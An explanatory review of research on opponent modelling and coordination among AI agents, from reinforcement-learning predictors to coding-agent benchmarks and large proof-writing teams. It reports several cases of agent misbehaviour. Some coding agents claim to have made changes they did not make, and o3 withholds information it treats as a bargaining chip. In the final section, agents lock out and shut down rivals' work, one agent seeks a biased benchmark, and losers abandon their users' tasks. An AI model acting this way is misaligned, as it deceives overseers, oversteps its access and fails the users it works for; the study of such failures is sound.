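Each of the four predictors did poorly in at least one environment when used alone. Predicting actions was generally weak but did very well in football. MIX matched or beat all four except in Kuhn poker, where the main thing to infer is a hidden card and predicting the opponent's observations worked slightly better.

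In one predator-prey test, OMG did worse than the agent with no opponent model. The agent faced predators it had met in training, and the researchers had not tried to make those predators behave differently from each other. They attribute the result to OMG's attempt to reconstruct the future state of the whole game when the agent can see only part of it. Another likely reason is that there is little to learn from modelling such similar opponents, so unreliable predictions introduce errors with little benefit. The researchers also had to adapt OMG from its original setting to one where the agent has a limited view.

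The ranking of the four predictors changed between environments while the rest of the agent stayed the same, which is fairly strong evidence that no fixed prediction is best everywhere. The evidence that MIX is the best way to combine them is weaker, because its designers ran all the comparisons and note that tuning the basic learning algorithm separately for each method could have changed the margins. They did rule out some simpler explanations, since MIX still came first when the other methods had opponent models of the same size, and it did better than a single network trained on all four predictions. In predator-prey, MIX took 4.3 hours to train, compared with 3.2 for the agent without an opponent model.

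### Is a forecast of one's own reward a model of intention?

The predictor of the agent's own reward is an odd kind of opponent model, because it never has to predict anything the opponent does. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that it captures the information about opponents that matters to the agent. To check that it contains such information at all, they trained a simple classifier to work out from the embedding which opponent the agent was facing. The classifier did well above chance in three environments, and better than one that used an untrained network. (Football has only one kind of opponent, so they left it out.)

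The embedding therefore carries information about the opponent, but recognising an opponent is different from knowing its intentions. The classifier could distinguish two opponents with the same goal if their habits differ. Opponents with different goals may also affect the agent's reward in the same way, in which case the predictor does not need to distinguish them.

In the warehouse, a reward predictor might learn that A will probably incur penalties over its next few steps when B sets off in a certain direction, which may be all A needs to choose the other aisle. If the managers then fit soft bumpers, reducing the penalty for a collision from 10 to 1, the prediction is wrong and A has to relearn it. If A had inferred B's goal, it would still be right about where B was going and could work out that the detour is no longer necessary.

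The forecast also depends on A's own policy. If A gets better at avoiding collisions, its expected reward rises even though B's plans haven't changed. So the embedding is better described as a summary of how the encounter is likely to go for A. The predator-prey and foraging results show that this summary can be very useful to A's policy, but "intention" is too loose a term for it if an intention is a goal or plan that B has committed to.

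### When a competitor benefits from inferring goals

Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested a model that predicts its opponent's goal. Two agents compete for food in a maze, and each sees only its surroundings. One agent, the learner, has a network that uses observations of the opponent to produce a map of where it is probably heading. After each training game, a program labels the opponent's earlier moves with the food it eventually reached, so the network can learn without access to the opponent's reasoning.

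On a map with scattered food, a learner that used these predictions scored 95% to 99.9% of what it would get from an even split in most cases where training succeeded, compared with 77% to 88% for a learner without them. It also trained more reliably than the learner without predictions, which sometimes failed to learn a sensible policy.

After training, the researchers blanked out the predictions to see whether the agent was still using them. On a map with dense food, the agent kept its advantage, so the advantage must have come mostly from better training rather than from predicting the opponent during play. On the map with scattered food, the agent did rely on the predictions, though less when it could see further.

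The model's advantage carried over to an unfamiliar opponent that was also looking for food. Among well-trained agents, the advantage disappeared against an opponent that could see everything and simply chased the learner. The model was meant to infer where on the map an opponent was heading, but this opponent was heading only for the learner.

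## Two coding agents working on the same program

A poker player or a rival for food has good reason to hide its plans. Two programmers who are adding features to the same program can simply tell each other theirs, so neither should have to infer the other's goal from its behaviour. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested how well AI coding agents work together under these conditions. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries, and each task works as follows:

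1. Two agents receive separate copies of the same code and a description of one feature each. Neither can see the other's description or copy.
2. They work at the same time and can message each other in plain English whenever they like. Each can take up to 100 actions.
3. A program merges their changes. If both agents have changed the same block of code, the standard merging tool reports a conflict. The program then tries keeping both versions, and if that fails too, it uses a small language model trained to clear up trivial conflicts.
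4. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features are compatible. But the researchers' separate solutions conflict in 77% of tasks, so agents usually have to coordinate.

For comparison, a single agent did both features. Khatua and colleagues put the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs at 25%, about half that of one agent. The task counts in their paper give slightly higher figures:

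| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

### What the messages achieved

Up to a fifth of the agents' actions were messages, but GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could communicate. For the other models, communication changed the success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

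The merging procedure is part of the reason. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, and would have raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20% if only the standard merging tool had been used. But keeping both versions of a conflicting block let many pairs succeed without communicating, which removed the advantage. Messages would probably be more useful to a team whose tools reject every conflict.

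When an agent stated a plan in its first message, the pair had conflicts in 29% of tasks, compared with 52% otherwise. Communication can also help language models outside *CooperBench*. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of agents explore, trade and fight in a survival game, and communication contributed more to their coordination than memory or reasoning did.

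### One failure in detail

One of the failed tasks used Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option called case_sensitive, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It should be off by default, to match an existing sorting function. Agent 2 had to add an option called reverse, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options go in the same few lines, which list the function's options, so separate edits would conflict.

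The agents noticed this and exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and that both options would go in together. Agent 2 replied that it would wait. Agent 1 later told it exactly where to insert reverse.

Agent 1's final code contained only case_sensitive, correctly set to off. Agent 2's final code contained both options, and Agent 2 reported that case_sensitive was on by default. Agent 1 had said that the default should match the sorting function, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

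Khatua and colleagues use this case to show that agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. The case also shows that it can be hard to identify a single cause of a failure. Agent 1 said both options would go in together but added only one. Agent 2 had information about its partner's feature and contradicted that information. Neither agent asked the other to confirm the default.

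### What fifty failures can show

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed tasks and grouped the failures by cause.

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent clearly stated what it was doing, and its partner acted as if it weren't |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent left out information or didn't answer a question |

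Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange that fits the description of wrong expectations. One agent warned its partner not to add the first agent's part of a file to the partner's copy, because this would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which contained an error. In a case of broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. In a communication failure, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

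A sample of 50 is too small to rank these causes. Even if the researchers chose the cases at random and labelled them all correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 56% for wrong expectations and from about 16% to 40% for poor communication. The sample suggests that all three problems are fairly common.

The labels also depend on judgement. People agreed with a language model's labels in 48 of 50 cases, but those labels described visible symptoms, such as an unanswered question. The paper reports no such check for its labels of the underlying causes. Since a single GPT-5 agent fails more than half of these tasks, some pairs might have failed even with perfect coordination.

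### Knowing a partner's plan and using it

If the labels are roughly right, most of these failures didn't come from ignorance of the partner's goal. In the cases of wrong expectations, the partner had stated its plan, but the agent failed to work out what the plan meant for its own code. Better goal recognition would have given the agent no new information.

Broken commitments are a different problem, because the agent knew its partner's plan but wrongly predicted that the partner would carry it out. Tambe's helicopter pilots could sometimes detect such a failure by seeing a teammate fly on when it should have landed. Coding agents working on separate copies of the program can't see each other's work, so they have to rely on each other's reports. Khatua and colleagues suggest making promises easier to check, for example by pasting the exact line of code into the message.

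Only the communication failures clearly involve missing information, and even in those cases the agent often needed a decision from its partner rather than knowledge of its partner's goal.

A larger study found the same gap between having information and using it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a fully booked clinic in which each patient had a separate agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone else's routine appointment. In some scenarios, the facts showing that a case was urgent arrived over several calls. In 57% of the cases where a team of Claude Opus 5 agents failed to book such a patient in time, the agent handling the case already had all the facts.

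The researchers then told the agents to act on information from other callers such as relatives, to book before ending the call, and not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit. Across all the clinic scenarios, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent that handled every patient without these instructions. According to Stanford HAI, the *CooperBench* researchers think that better prompting won't solve the problem and that models need training in collaboration. The clinic result shows that instructions can be enough when designers know which mistakes to expect.

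### One agent with the last word

In May 2026, the CooperBench project published results for a newer model, GPT-5.5. Paired agents could now fetch each other's code through Git, a system for sharing and merging changes. The project also tested a structured team of two, with a lead, a task list and shared notes.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pair | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
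| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Team with a lead | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and an unstructured pair is now 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. The newer model may be better at coordinating, but access to the partner's code probably helped too. The software that runs the agents also seems to matter. In a test of about 50 tasks with different software, the success rate was 56% for one agent and 42% for a pair.

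In the structured team, the lead writes its own feature, collects its partner's code, combines the two, reruns the tests and submits the result. It can read its partner's finished code, so it doesn't have to predict what its partner will write. The lead typically works for another two minutes after its partner has finished. This arrangement also makes the lead a single point of failure. In 87% of the team's failures, the tests could not run, mostly because the submitted code was broken or could not be applied.

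In an unstructured pair, neither agent is assigned to combine the work. The two versions conflicted in 56% of tasks, and the evaluation then used only the first agent's version. In another 32%, the agents submitted identical code, which the report attributes to agents copying each other and losing one of the features. That explanation can't be true of every case. Only 13% of pairs produced versions that merged cleanly, yet 51% of pairs passed, so many of the conflicting or identical versions must have contained both features.

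The project then removed parts of the structure one at a time, always keeping the lead.

| Team | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full structure | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Without the task list | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Without the shared notes | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Without the set protocol | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The drop without shared notes is unlikely to be due to chance, while the drop without the task list is borderline. The improvement without the protocol could easily be due to chance, and in the full benchmark the protocol made almost no difference. Under the protocol, the lead spent time reminding its partner to mark tasks as done.

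With a lead but no shared notes, the team did worse than a single agent, which scored 54% on a sample of 50 tasks, so a lead alone is not enough. The project didn't test a team that had the notes and task list but no lead, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the lead.

### Two halves of a maze

Language models also do worse together on tasks other than coding. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues gave two agents copies of the same small maze, each with about half the squares hidden. The agents had to agree on every move. As a baseline, a single agent received both partial maps. Almost all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

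The agents knew that they shared a goal, but they had not agreed on how to describe the maze. In one run, two copies of Grok-3 used coordinates such as (1,2), which one meant as row 1, column 2 and the other read as column 1, row 2. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so the agents did not notice the mismatch at first. This resembles the problem of the light in Cat and Dog, except that here the agents could have agreed on what the coordinates meant in one message.

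Stronger models were more likely to do that. OpenAI's o3 opened by explaining its coordinates, listing what it could see and asking for specific missing squares. Agents score 1 for reaching the goal and less the further they end up from it. Together, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, because o3 then tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weak agents that continued without it, while bringing o3 in later helped less.

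### Withholding information at no gain

Agents may also understand a partner's needs and still not help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with groups of ten copies of the same model. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory shows who holds what. Sending a piece is free, the sender keeps a copy, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs and answers every request completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

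The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to distinguish unwillingness from incompetence. The table shows each group's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
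| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

o3 did very well when answers were automated, so it could request information and complete tasks. It did badly when requests were automated, which suggests that it was not sharing information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed or finishing its tasks.

Other evidence suggests that o3 withheld information. In normal play it answered only 60% of requests, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A sharing bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled its output. But o3 wrote that it would wait before sending anything so that it could "retain what I need", as if it would lose what it sent. Some of its apparent unwillingness to share may therefore have come from misunderstanding the rules.

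The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in normal play, so withholding doesn't explain why it completed only half the possible tasks. Its output also fell when the requests were automated, even though automation should have made its job easier. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

Modelling its partner's goal would not have helped o3, because each request stated exactly what the partner needed. If its written reasoning is a reliable guide, o3's mistake was to assume that its teammates would give nothing without getting something in return.

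### A thousand agents and one proof

Some large teams of language-model agents work very well. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and required 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The researchers solved this by moving the agents to a platform that showed which statements still needed proofs.

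Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The researchers told the lead to divide the problem into parts and assign them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They had a head start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project.

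Formal proof suits a team whose members know little about each other. A mathematical statement specifies exactly what its proof must establish, and a computer can check the proof, so a helper can use another agent's result without knowing how it was proved or trusting that agent's report. The two agents working on Jinja had neither a precise joint specification nor a way to check each other's code. The proof experiment had no comparison team without a lead, so it shows what a structured team can do but not which parts of the structure were necessary.

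### Roles, rules and partners

Agents can rely on assigned roles instead of modelling each other if the designer can divide the work cleanly and the agents can check each other's results. Each agent then needs to know only what the other will deliver. This is easiest when a single designer sets every agent's goal, as in the proof.

Assigning roles helps less when the failure has another cause. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that represented different people placing a group order, where one person had made a special request. In reruns of failed Claude Opus 5 orders, the team honoured the request 47% of the time when only a lead could complete the order and 46% of the time without a lead. The agent placing the order often hadn't yet received the message about the request. Blocking the order until that agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

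In another of their tests, teams of Opus 5 agents had to choose which code changes to merge before a deadline. They achieved 81% of the best possible value on their own, and 97% when they had a lead and knew the release manager's priorities. Teams that knew the priorities but had no lead did about as well as those that had both. Simply naming a leader may also achieve little. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents built a computer game, and making one of them the CEO made little difference to the results, which were poor in every version.

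### When no one is in charge

Agents with no lead and no agreed priorities may leave decisions to each other. In a third test by Paliskara and colleagues, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. As the group grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

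Agents can also fight each other. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were sabotaging them, and responded by locking each other out and writing programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work.

Understanding the other agents' goals was valuable here. Some agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders rather than being hostile. These agents often agreed on a truce, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the most recent model tested in this conflict, 98% ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes this partly to the older models' failure to consider the other agents' goals, but it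 didn't test that explanation by telling the agents each other's instructions at the start.

A truce between agents doesn't necessarily serve their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks.
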